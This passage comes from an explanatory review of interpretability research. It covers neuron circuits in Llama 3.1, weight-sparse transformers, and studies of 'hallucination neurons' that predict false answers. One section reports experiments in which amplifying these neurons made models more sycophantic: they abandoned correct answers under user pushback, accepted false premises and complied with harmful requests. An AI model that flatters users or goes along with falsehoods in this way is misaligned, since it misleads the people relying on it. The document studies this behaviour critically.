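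A fourth rule deals with the product in each SwiGLU neuron. If the two factors are $3x$ and $2x$, the activation is $6x^2$. At $x = 1$ the activation is 6 but the gradient is 12, so multiplying the input by the gradient gives twice the activation. RelP halves the gradient wherever two factors multiply, and Arora and colleagues prove that the scores then add up correctly from layer to layer.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four templates. The researchers measured both on the original model, so errors in the simplified copy could lead them to choose the wrong neurons but could not inflate the scores.

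Other tests of RelP gave mixed results. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari (2025) compared the method's scores with the effects of actually replacing activations in GPT-2 Large. For MLP outputs, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for a method based on ordinary gradients. But when Arora and colleagues ranked whole attention heads and MLP layers in Llama 3.1 on five tasks, RelP and an ordinary-gradient method had the same average error, 0.08. RelP's advantage therefore seems to depend on the model and on the components being ranked.

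### 200 out of 459,000

The paper counts a neuron separately at each token position. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or about 459,000 in total, and "The secretaries near the cars" has six positions, including a marker at the start. The 200 therefore come from about 2.75 million candidates, or about 0.007% of them. They may also include fewer than 200 different neurons, because the same neuron can be counted at several positions. In a 500-unit circuit for this template, for example, neuron 12056 in layer 19 (counting layers from zero) appears at "secretaries", "near" and "cars".

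Some of the neurons in that circuit are clearly related to the task. Neuron 4140 in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages and matters most at "secretaries" and "near". At "cars", where the model predicts the verb, the highest-scoring neuron is neuron 11158 in layer 30. It activates positively on the English pronoun "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Middle layers thus mostly represent whether the subject is singular or plural, and late layers determine the form of the verb.

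The figure of 200 is compatible with the finding by Szatkowski and colleagues that Llama 3.1 8B needs about half of its neurons on a typical token, because the two experiments tested different abilities. Szatkowski's group set neurons to zero and required good answers on nine general tests, while Arora's group set them to their averages and required only a preference between two forms of one verb. A neuron that makes "is" and "are" equally more likely helps the model write a sentence, but it has no effect on $m$, so it doesn't need to be in the circuit.

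### Sparse autoencoders

The popular alternative to neurons is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that researchers train on a model's activations. It turns a vector $x$ into a longer list of features,

$$f = \sigma(W(x - b) + c)$$

and then tries to rebuild $x$ from them. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few active features, in the hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable thing. The SAEs in this comparison had eight times as many features as the vectors had coordinates, or about 32,800 per layer.

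SAE features gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons did with integrated gradients, but this gap closed with RelP. The comparison favored the SAEs in one respect. An SAE never rebuilds its input exactly, and the researchers let the leftover error enter a circuit as a single unit if its score was high enough. That unit can contain any information the SAE missed, in a form nobody can interpret. Neurons leave no such error and require no extra training.

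The two kinds of circuit may not be equally easy to understand, even when they are the same size. Arora and colleagues used automatically generated descriptions of what each neuron responds to, many of which were unhelpful. In a separate experiment on addition, neuron 10436 in layer 28 mattered almost only when the answer ended in 7, but its description mentions years such as 2017 in texts about US presidents. The researchers also admit that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

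### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The researchers asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" to see whether neurons could reveal steps of reasoning. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but it writes only "Austin". An earlier study had traced these steps in one of Anthropic's Claude models using features from a trained replacement for the MLP layers.

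For the Dallas question, RelP selected 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the total score of the model's five most likely next tokens. Arora and colleagues then picked 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Examples of what they respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | "Capital" in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | "State" in several languages; statehood |
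| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | Contexts in which the name of a capital comes next |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un", among others |

The researchers steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and the changes fitted the groups' names. For example, when they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capital of another state.

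In most of 50 questions of this type, the researchers could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", by adjusting a single neuron in the "say a capital" group, number 8079 in layer 23. They multiplied its activation by values from 0, which removes the neuron's output, to 2, which doubles it. These values are much less extreme than the −3 that Yona and colleagues used on the Obama neuron, so the result is less likely to come from an unnatural activation.

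The evidence for the six groups is weaker. The researchers chose the 23 neurons by their descriptions and selected a multiplier for each group, which made it easier to find effects that matched the names. They did not show that the 23 neurons alone were enough for the model to answer the question. High scores and fitting descriptions also do not guarantee that steering a group will change the top answer, since the "state" neurons had both and steering them left it unchanged.

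Before studying these circuits, the researchers removed 12 neurons that appeared for every task and at many token positions. They describe these neurons as always active, like neuron C in the four-neuron example.

In a third task, the model had to give the opposites of six words in nine languages. Hundreds of neurons had scores that depended strongly on the language of the question, but none of them alone controlled the language of the answer.

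### What keeps running outside the circuit

The verb circuits contain only MLP neurons, so the test leaves all attention layers running. In "The secretaries near the cars", only attention can carry the fact that the subject is plural from "secretaries" to "cars". The 200 neurons are therefore enough only when every attention layer is also running.

The faithfulness formula corrects for part of attention's contribution by subtracting $m(\varnothing)$, the model's score with every neuron set to its average and attention still running. It cannot correct for effects that depend on neurons and attention together. For example, if one neuron detects a plural noun, attention moves the result, and a second neuron uses it to select the verb, the effect would disappear without attention, but the formula attributes all of it to the neuron circuit.

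Neurons outside the circuit also still contribute, because their averages retain whatever the test sentences have in common. Since every sentence in a template has the same structure, the average at each position can still indicate that a noun has just ended and a verb should follow. The averages lack only the difference between singular and plural, which the circuit has to supply. If the sentences had more varied structures, the averages would retain less useful information and the circuit would probably need to be larger.

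The templates also help RelP find the neurons. Partner sentences are nearly identical, so most neurons have similar activations on both and receive scores near zero. To test how much this matters, the researchers chose neurons without using the partner sentences, multiplying the gradient by the whole activation instead of by the difference between the activations on the two sentences. Circuits made of neurons were still much smaller than circuits made of output coordinates, and RelP still did better than integrated gradients. But the sentences came from the same four templates, so the test doesn't show how many neurons the model needs for ordinary text.

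An appendix reports a rerun of the version without partner sentences, this time using zero ablation. Neurons again gave the smallest circuits, and RelP again did better than integrated gradients. This supports the ranking of the methods, which is a weaker claim than saying that 200 neurons are enough when all the others are set to zero.

The paper is inconsistent about which replacement values the main test used. The main text describes mean ablation, but an appendix describes inserting activations from the partner sentence. The second method would be a harder test, because the neurons outside the circuit would then push the output toward the wrong verb and the circuit would have to outweigh them.

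The comparison between neurons and output coordinates gave similar results in two other models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. In the 2B model, using neurons again reduced circuit size by a factor of about 100. In both models, circuits of neurons came close to circuits of SAE features.

### Several circuits can pass the same test

A circuit with nearly perfect scores may not be the only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had learned XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output.

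The researchers deleted different combinations of neurons and connections and tested what remained. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error. Since the network has only six hidden neurons, many of these circuits must overlap.

Each circuit also had several possible interpretations. For example, two different procedures give XOR: "at least one input is 1, but not both", and "the first is 1 and the second is not, or the reverse". Méloux and colleagues looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a simple logical operation that fitted its activations, and found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit.

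No network had only one explanation (a circuit together with an interpretation of its neurons), and the problem grew with the size of the network. The median number of explanations was 38 with two neurons per hidden layer and 910,000 with five, even though the search left out the largest circuits.

Networks that learned several logical operations at once had fewer valid circuits, at least up to four operations. Language models learn far more than four tasks, which might leave fewer alternative circuits, but they are also vastly larger, which might allow more. Méloux and colleagues also studied a network, larger than the ones trained on logic, that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They could not check every circuit in it, so they searched only the last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits.

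Arora's test is stricter in one way than that of Méloux and colleagues, who only required a circuit to give the right outputs. The completeness part of Arora's test also requires the rest of the model to fail without the circuit. Suppose two separate groups of neurons can each produce the right verb. Either group alone has a faithfulness of 1, but removing one leaves the other in place, so neither has a completeness near 0.

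A complete circuit can still have alternatives that overlap with it. If neurons 1 and 2 are essential and either neuron 3 or neuron 4 can complete the computation, then {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4} both pass, because each set works alone and removing either set removes neurons 1 and 2. The 200 neurons in Llama could likewise be one of many sets with similar scores. Méloux and colleagues note that this may not matter if the aim is only to predict or control a model. It matters more if the aim is to identify which neurons produced a particular output.

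### Training with most weights at zero

Arora and colleagues looked for small circuits in an ordinary dense model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained small transformers on computer-generated Python code, giving each neuron only a few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

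After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with dense matrices and gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point, a much less severe limit than the one on weights.

To measure how simple the resulting circuits were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task is to close quoted text with the same quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

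The search gave each unit a trainable number that determined whether the unit stayed in the circuit, and it rewarded circuits for being accurate and small. It found much smaller circuits than ranking units by attribution did. If the same holds for Llama, the verb task may require fewer than 200 neurons, since Arora and colleagues chose the 200 by ranking.

In other respects, the OpenAI test was more demanding than Arora's. It removed parts of the attention layers as well as neurons. It also replaced activations with their averages over the general training data rather than over sentences from one template, so the averages contained less information about the task. The test left one component running, a table that adjusts the scores of possible next tokens based only on the current token.

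On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

### How one circuit closes a quotation

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections, including two MLP neurons and one attention head. It works in two steps:

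1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron has a positive activation on any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive on double marks and negative on single ones.
2. In a later layer, the attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text. A positive value makes a double mark more likely and a negative value a single one.

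The two neurons and the parts of the attention head that the circuit uses have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough for a researcher to inspect them all by hand.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all earlier tokens, and another compares the average with a threshold. This explanation predicts that the model will close too few brackets when a nested list is long, because the extra tokens lower the average. Suppose the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model closes both. The same two among 40 tokens give 0.05, so the model closes only one.

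Gao and colleagues found this error in the full sparse model, which often failed on long nested lists. They could also cause the opposite error by putting extra open brackets in a comment before a simple list. Predicting mistakes on new inputs is better evidence for an explanation than a high faithfulness score, because many circuits can reproduce the answers on a fixed set of test sentences.

On harder tasks, the circuits were often more complicated, with a concept spread over several units that also had other roles. The researchers also tried replacing each supposedly irrelevant activation with any value it takes on ordinary data, which is a stricter test than mean ablation. In early experiments, the circuits did much worse on this test.

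### The cost of few connections

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because current chips are designed to multiply dense matrices. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones, and they had difficulty keeping circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

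At a fixed model size, removing more weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller and predictions better. A wider model spreads the same number of connections over more neurons, so each neuron can have a narrower role.

The group also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained a four-layer sparse model alongside an existing dense model, and trained "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. They then changed the sparse model's signal for double quotation marks to its value for single ones and translated the change into the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to write a single mark. A similar experiment on colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. Both experiments show that the translated signal can steer the dense model,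 but not that the dense model normally uses the same circuit.

### What dense wiring changes

The sixteenfold difference exaggerates how widely dense models spread a task over neurons, because it counts connections. The search removes units but not individual connections, so in a dense model every remaining neuron is connected to every remaining channel, however small the weight. If a circuit keeps ten neurons that each read from ten channels and write to ten others, those 30 units have 200 connections in a dense model but might have 15 in a sparse one.

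The results for Llama support this distinction. Arora and colleagues could reduce the verb task to about 200 neurons, but reducing the connections was much harder. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. A densely connected network can therefore have a small number of important neurons, but the connections make it difficult to explain how those neurons affect one another.

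Sparse training shows that the simple coding tasks require fewer connections than a dense model has. The extra connections may still be useful, since a dense model reaches the same ability with far less computation. One possible reason is superposition, in which features share neurons. Removing most connections makes this sharing harder, so the model needs more neurons to do the same work.

The dense and sparse models may still solve some tasks in similar ways. The long lists that caused errors in the sparse model also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This would be expected if the dense models also averaged over brackets, but other procedures could fail on long lists for different reasons.

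*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a follow-up from July 2026, examined single weights instead of whole circuits. It tested one of the sparse coding models, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. In the sparse models, but not the dense ones, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually. A weight in a dense model can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so its role in one task reveals little about its role in another.

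## Hallucination neurons and three attempts to test them

Language models often give plausible but false answers, called hallucinations. If about 200 neurons are enough to choose a verb form, a small set might also reveal a false answer, or even cause it. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that fewer than one in 1,000 of a model's neurons are enough to predict whether its answer is false. (This Tsinghua University group is separate from the OpenAI group that trained sparse transformers.) Three papers tested the claim in April, July and September 2026. All three detected false answers from neurons, but none found that suppressing the selected neurons made factual answers more accurate.

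### A contribution score for one neuron

Gao and colleagues measured each neuron's contribution, not its activation. At one token, the score of neuron $j$ is

$$\text{CETT}_j = \frac{|a_j|\,\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert \sum_i a_i v_i\rVert}$$

where $a_i$ is a neuron's activation and $v_i$ is its output vector. CETT stands for "cumulative errors of tail truncation". The name comes from Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *ReLU² Wins*, who wanted to know how many weak neurons a model could skip. They added up the outputs of all neurons below a threshold and divided the size of this sum by the size of the layer's whole output. In LLaMA-2 7B, skipping the weakest 70% of neurons gave a CETT of about 0.2 and lowered average test performance by about 1%.

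A neuron's score is the relative error in the layer's output if that neuron is set to zero. The scores don't add up to 1, although Gao and colleagues describe each one as the fraction of the information flow that comes from the neuron. If one neuron contributes (3, 0) and another contributes (−2, 0), the layer's output is (1, 0) and their scores are 3 and 2. The score also doesn't measure whether the neuron makes the true answer more or less likely.

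### Training a probe on stable errors

The training questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with short answers. Each model answered every question ten times, with some randomness in word choice. The researchers kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly without refusing. This filter removed lucky guesses and occasional slips. GPT-4o then marked the words that contained the answer, such as "Paris" in "The answer is Paris".

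For each response, the researchers averaged every neuron's score over the answer tokens and, separately, over the remaining tokens, which gave 4,000 sets of scores in total. They counted only the 1,000 sets from the answer tokens of false responses as positive examples, so the probe could not succeed just by detecting that the model was stating an answer.

The probe estimates the probability that an answer is false from a weighted sum of the scores, $\sum_j \theta_j\,\text{CETT}_j$. The researchers trained it with an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$, which makes most weights exactly zero. Radford and colleagues had also used an L1 penalty when they found the sentiment neuron. The neurons with positive weights are the "H-neurons", which tend to contribute more when the answer is false.

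$\lambda$ determines how many neurons remain. Gao and colleagues chose the value that maximized the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out answers and the model's accuracy on TriviaQA with the H-neurons suppressed. The list therefore depends partly on an ablation, and choosing $\lambda$ this way tends to exclude neurons that the model needs for correct answers.

Questions that a model always gets wrong are also likely to be about more obscure people and places. A neuron that responds to unfamiliar names could therefore predict false answers without contributing to them.

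### Detection in six models

Gao and colleagues tested the probes on new questions, with one response per question and equal numbers of true and false answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For comparison, they trained probes on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Each cell below gives the accuracy with H-neurons, followed by the accuracy with random neurons:

| Model | H-neurons per million | TriviaQA | NQ-Open (web questions) | BioASQ (biomedical) | Invented entities |
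|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 350 | 78.4% / 61.7% | 71.5% / 56.1% | 75.5% / 59.4% | 91.1% / 80.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 10 | 81.0% / 61.1% | 71.3% / 56.8% | 69.5% / 52.8% | 86.6% / 57.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100 | 76.9% / 62.0% | 70.7% / 59.7% | 71.0% / 56.0% | 71.9% / 56.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 180 | 83.6% / 65.2% | 68.6% / 58.5% | 72.0% / 61.8% | 95.9% / 58.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 70.1% / 56.1% | 63.3% / 53.0% | 66.0% / 52.9% | 43.1% / 50.6% |
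| Llama-3.3-70B | 10 | 82.7% / 68.4% | 67.2% / 58.9% | 74.3% / 66.9% | 96.7% / 69.6% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the list contains only about nine of roughly 459,000 neurons, yet it identified false TriviaQA answers with 70.1% accuracy.

The paper states that H-neurons did better than random neurons in every model and setting, but its table contains an exception. When Llama-3.1-8B answered questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine with a made-up name, accuracy was 43.1% with H-neurons and 50.6% with random neurons.

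Random neurons also gave better-than-chance accuracy on TriviaQA in every model, from 56.1% to 68.4%, so some information about false answers must exist outside the H-neurons.

### False premises and sycophancy

To test whether H-neurons affect behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 3. They then used four tests of whether a model goes along with something it should resist. They did not measure whether ordinary factual answers became more or less accurate.

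In one test, the researchers asked questions with a false premise, such as that cats have feathers, and counted how often the model answered without correcting it. To test sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user), they first asked a question that the model answered correctly. They then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and counted how often the model changed to a wrong answer. The other two tests used misleading background texts and harmful requests.

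All four rates generally rose with $\alpha$. The average slope was about 3.03 in the three smaller models and 2.40 in the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of $\alpha$, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 3 increased the rates by roughly 9 and 7 points. Some curves were irregular. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, sycophancy rose and then fell.

Gao and colleagues conclude that H-neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request even when the response is false or unsafe. On this view, a model that invents an answer and one that accepts a false premise are both giving the user what they seem to want. This would explain why neurons selected using trivia questions also affect sycophancy.

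The main weakness is that the researchers used random neurons as a comparison only for detection, not when they tripled activations. Tripling the activations of other neurons might have had similar effects. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), which looks for neurons linked to invented references, also suppresses the same number of random neurons as a control, in five separate trials.

General damage could also raise the sycophancy score, since a model that makes more mistakes will replace more correct answers with wrong ones. But damage doesn't easily explain why suppressing the H-neurons lowered the rates.

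Another reason the test with misleading texts is hard to interpret is that Gao and colleagues count answers taken from the text as over-compliance. The model is prompted to give such answers, and the benchmark itself scores them as correct.

### The same neurons before instruction training

A chat model starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and then receives further training to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues applied the probes from six chat models to the corresponding base models without retraining the probes. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

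The probes did better than chance for all six base models on all three sets of real questions, and scored above 0.86 for the Mistral models on TriviaQA. Instruction training had also changed the H-neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons. When neurons are ranked from 0 (most changed) to 1 (least changed), an average of 0.5 would mean no tendency either way. The H-neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral-Small and above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models.

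Gao and colleagues infer that H-neurons arise when a model learns to predict text, because this training rewards fluent continuations whether or not they are true. Their results show that the neurons could already distinguish true from false answers at that stage. The results are weaker evidence that over-compliance existed then, since a base model would also show a difference between familiar and unfamiliar names.

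### Why an L1 penalty keeps one of two similar neurons

As with the sentiment neuron, an L1 penalty can hide other neurons that carry the same signal. If the neurons are nearly identical, its choice between them is also arbitrary. Suppose that neurons A and B have nearly identical scores on every answer, and that the probe needs a total weight of 2 on them to separate true answers from false ones. The table compares an L1 penalty with an L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights instead of their absolute values:

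| Weight on A | Weight on B | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The L2 penalty is lowest when the neurons share the weight. The L1 penalty is the same in all three cases, so a tiny difference in the neurons' scores decides which one the probe keeps. If B's scores are 1% larger than A's, a weight of 1.98 on B alone gives the same result with a penalty of 1.98, and the probe drops A. In another sample of questions, A's scores might be slightly larger and the probe would drop B, even though the network had not changed.

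With 1,000 near-copies instead of two, the list could still contain a single neuron. The list's length would show how few neurons the probe needs, not how many carry the signal. Suppressing the listed neuron would leave the other 999 in place.

Real neurons are less alike than this. If each has its own noise, combining several improves the prediction, so the probe may keep more than one. Which neurons it keeps becomes more arbitrary as their correlation approaches 1.

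### Correlated neurons in Gemma 3 4B

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They adapted the original method and trained a separate probe for each set of questions.

The detection result replicated. In Gemma 3 4B, the probe for TriviaQA kept nine of 348,160 neurons and had an AUROC of 0.811. The probe for BioASQ kept eight and reached 0.974, while the one for NQ-Open kept four and reached only 0.628. Results for MedGemma were slightly lower on all three datasets.

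Cavus and colleagues say that their detection gaps exceed the original ones on two datasets, but they compare how far their AUROC exceeds 0.5 with how far the original paper's accuracy exceeds that of random neurons. The TriviaQA probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on true and false answers, allows a closer comparison. It was 71.2% on TriviaQA, 65.3% on NQ-Open and 78.1% on BioASQ, while Gao and colleagues reported 76.9%, 70.7% and 71.0% in the same model. Cavus and colleagues also labeled refusals as incorrect, so a question that the model refused ten times would count as a hallucination. The original study excluded such questions.

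For each selected neuron, they then searched for an unselected one that correlated strongly with it. (For TriviaQA, they used a repeat run that had selected ten neurons.) Of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron, and the highest correlation was 0.973. At a correlation of 0.7, one neuron accounts for only about half of the variance in the other, so although some of the 19 have a near-copy, others may have only a partial substitute.

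The researchers also repeated the selection on five random resamples of the training answers and measured agreement by Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 0.47 for TriviaQA, 0.69 for BioASQ and 0.45 for NQ-Open. Two lists of ten neurons with a similarity of 0.47 share about six. Random lists would share almost none, so the selection is not pure chance, but about four places in ten depend on which questions are in the sample.

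Switching to an L2 penalty changed the lists far more. When Cavus and colleagues took the same number of neurons with the largest L2 weights, only one of the ten TriviaQA neurons remained, along with two of the eight for BioASQ and none of the four for NQ-Open. One would expect this if the selected neurons have many near-copies, because an L2 penalty divides the weight among the copies, so each ranks low.

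### A few hundred random neurons

If many neurons carry the signal, a large enough random sample should detect false answers about as well as a selected one. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical questions in *Readable but Not Controllable*. They collected about 21,000 answers each from three models adapted to medicine and the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the layer where detection worked best, they ranked neurons by how well each separated true answers from false ones, then compared the top neurons with random sets of the same size.

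The selected neurons did better mainly when the sets had fewer than about 50 neurons. By about 300, random sets had caught up. The last column of the table gives the AUROC of a classifier that knows only which of the four datasets a question came from, calculated from the error counts in the paper:

| Model | Best probe | 500 random neurons | Whole layer | Dataset only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 | 0.72 |
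| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 | 0.67 |

Knowing the dataset helps because error rates differ so much between datasets. Meditron was wrong on 74% of questions from a medical licensing exam but on only 5% of an automatically generated set about research papers. A probe can therefore score well by recognising the type of question. When the researchers trained and tested Meditron's probe on one dataset at a time, its AUROC was only 0.58 and 0.61 on the two sets of exam questions, but 0.85 and 0.94 on the two sets about research papers.

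This weakens the comparison with random neurons in Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, since almost any few hundred neurons could probably distinguish an exam question from one about a research paper. The evidence is better for Llama, whose probes reached at least 0.785 on each dataset separately. But the comparison with random neurons used all four datasets together, so even in Llama some of the shared signal may come from the type of question.

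Two other results support the view that no short list of neurons is special. Vankadaru and colleagues ranked the neurons by CETT and by a simpler measure of activity, the gate value alone. Probes based on the two measures almost always had AUROCs within 0.003 of each other, but the two lists of the top 50 neurons shared only one to four neurons. An L1 probe on these data kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons, while one of Cavus and colleagues' probes kept nine. The number of neurons an L1 probe keeps evidently depends on the data and the strength of the penalty.

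Detection also worked before the model had written anything. Detectors that used only Llama's activations from the prompt had AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.95 on the four datasets, close to the results from the first generated token. Much of the signal in this experiment thus predicts that the model is likely to get the question wrong, and need not come from any process that produces the false answer.

### Transfer between subjects and question formats

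Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether a probe trained on one subject works on another. They trained L1 probes on six kinds of question in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 when a probe was tested on its own domain and 0.563 on the other domains. The last column averages each probe's results over the five domains on which it had not been trained:

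| Training domain | Task | AUROC on the same domain | Average AUROC on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Short written answer | 0.861 | 0.589 |
| Law | Choose one of five options | 0.796 | 0.570 |
| Finance | Label a text's sentiment (three options) | 0.811 | 0.555 |
| Science | Choose one of four options | 0.802 | 0.584 |
| Morality | Judge an action (two options) | 0.846 | 0.575 |
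| Computer code | Detect a vulnerability (two options) | 0.585 | 0.507 |

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different subjects involve different hallucination neurons. This seems to contradict the other results on transfer. In Gemma 3 4B, the probe that Cavus and colleagues trained on TriviaQA reached an AUROC of 0.868 on biomedical questions, higher than its 0.811 on TriviaQA. The average AUROC over all six transfers between their three datasets was 0.73.

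Question format could explain much of the difference. TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ all require written answers, so moving a probe between them changes the subject but keeps the task similar. In the six-domain study, only the general-knowledge questions have this format. The best transfers in that study were from law to science (0.698) and from science to law (0.722). Vaddi and Vaddi attribute these to shared logical reasoning, but law and science are also the only two domains with four or five answer options.

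Probes also transferred poorly between medical datasets. Across the four models Vankadaru and colleagues tested, a probe's average AUROC was 0.77 on the dataset it was trained on and 0.59 on the other three. The drop was almost as large as in the six-domain study, although every question was about medicine. Probes transferred better between the two sets of exam questions and between the two sets about research papers (0.67 on average) than from one type to the other (0.55). The type of question therefore seems to affect transfer more than the broad subject does.

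None of these studies changed the format while keeping the questions the same. Asking the TriviaQA questions with and without answer options would distinguish between the two explanations.

Errors also mean different things in the six domains. A model that gives a wrong sentiment label or moral judgement has made a mistake but has not invented a fact. In tasks with two options, a probe may learn which option the model chose. If a model's errors are mostly "yes" on one task and mostly "no" on another, a probe that detects "yes" will do worse than chance on the second. This could explain why a probe trained on code in one model, Nemotron-4B, scored only 0.210 on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi see that result as a sign of interference between domains, but it rests on 66 test examples, and one model's tests on moral questions had only 26.

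Another difference is that Vaddi and Vaddi calculated CETT without dividing by the size of the layer's output, so their probes could respond to overall changes in that size between tasks. Normalising the scores made little difference to detection in the medical models, but it might matter more when the format changes.

Even a real failure to transfer would not prove that each subject has its own hallucination neurons. An L1 probe keeps one of several correlated neurons, and that neuron may stop tracking the shared signal on a new task while the others still track it. Conversely, Cavus and colleagues found no neuron on both the NQ-Open and BioASQ lists, yet the NQ-Open probe reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ. Comparing short lists therefore reveals little about whether two tasks use the same signal.

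### Suppressing the selected neurons

All three 2026 papers also changed the activations of the selected neurons and measured how often the model's answers were correct. Cavus and colleagues set them to zero, using 500 questions per condition, and compared the result with that of suppressing the same number of random neurons in the same layers:

| Model and questions | Normal accuracy | Selected neurons at zero | Random neurons at zero | Difference between the two |
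|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 48.2% | −1.0 point |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% | −2.7 points |

In Gemma, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, but suppressing random neurons lowered it by 1.4. The difference is one percentage point, or five questions in 500. The paper describes the effect as statistically significant beyond the random baseline, but its test compared suppression only with the unaltered model. In MedGemma, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while suppressing random neurons raised it by twice as much, 1.8 points. Changes of a point or two are therefore weak evidence that the selected neurons have a special role.

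The direction of the effect is also unexpected, because removing neurons that cause false answers should make a model more accurate. A possible explanation is that the selected neurons drive over-compliance. Suppressing them might then make the model refuse more often, and Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as incorrect.

The other two papers found even less. Vaddi and Vaddi multiplied the neurons' activations in three models by factors from 0 to 3, the same range Gao and colleagues used. Zeroing the activations changed the rate of false answers within a domain by 0.19 percentage points, and tripling them by 0.06. Neither change was statistically significant.

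Vankadaru and colleagues steered neurons in a single layer and measured how much the model's output changed. The change was 0.012 for selected neurons and 0.008 for random ones, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference just included zero. Stronger steering didn't reliably make answers more or less accurate. They also shifted the layer's activations along the average difference between false and correct answers. None of their 16 comparisons between targeted steering and controls was significant after correction for multiple tests, though several included fewer than 50 false answers and could have missed a small effect.

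Redundancy would explain why detecting hallucinations is so much easier than controlling them. A probe can read the signal from any one of many correlated neurons, but suppressing a few of them leaves the rest unchanged. Alternatively, the neurons may respond to a difficult question without influencing the answer, so suppressing all of them would not help either.

These results don't directly contradict the scaling experiments of Gao and colleagues, which measured compliance instead of factual accuracy. A neuron could make a model more likely to attempt an answer without affecting which answer it gives. If the model doesn't know the capital of a country, suppressing such a neuron might change its answer from a wrong city to "I don't know", but could not change it to the right city. One could test this by scaling the H-neurons and a matched set of random neurons on the same questions, and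 counting correct answers, false answers and refusals separately.

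## Single neurons that switch language or arithmetic, and why gradients miss them

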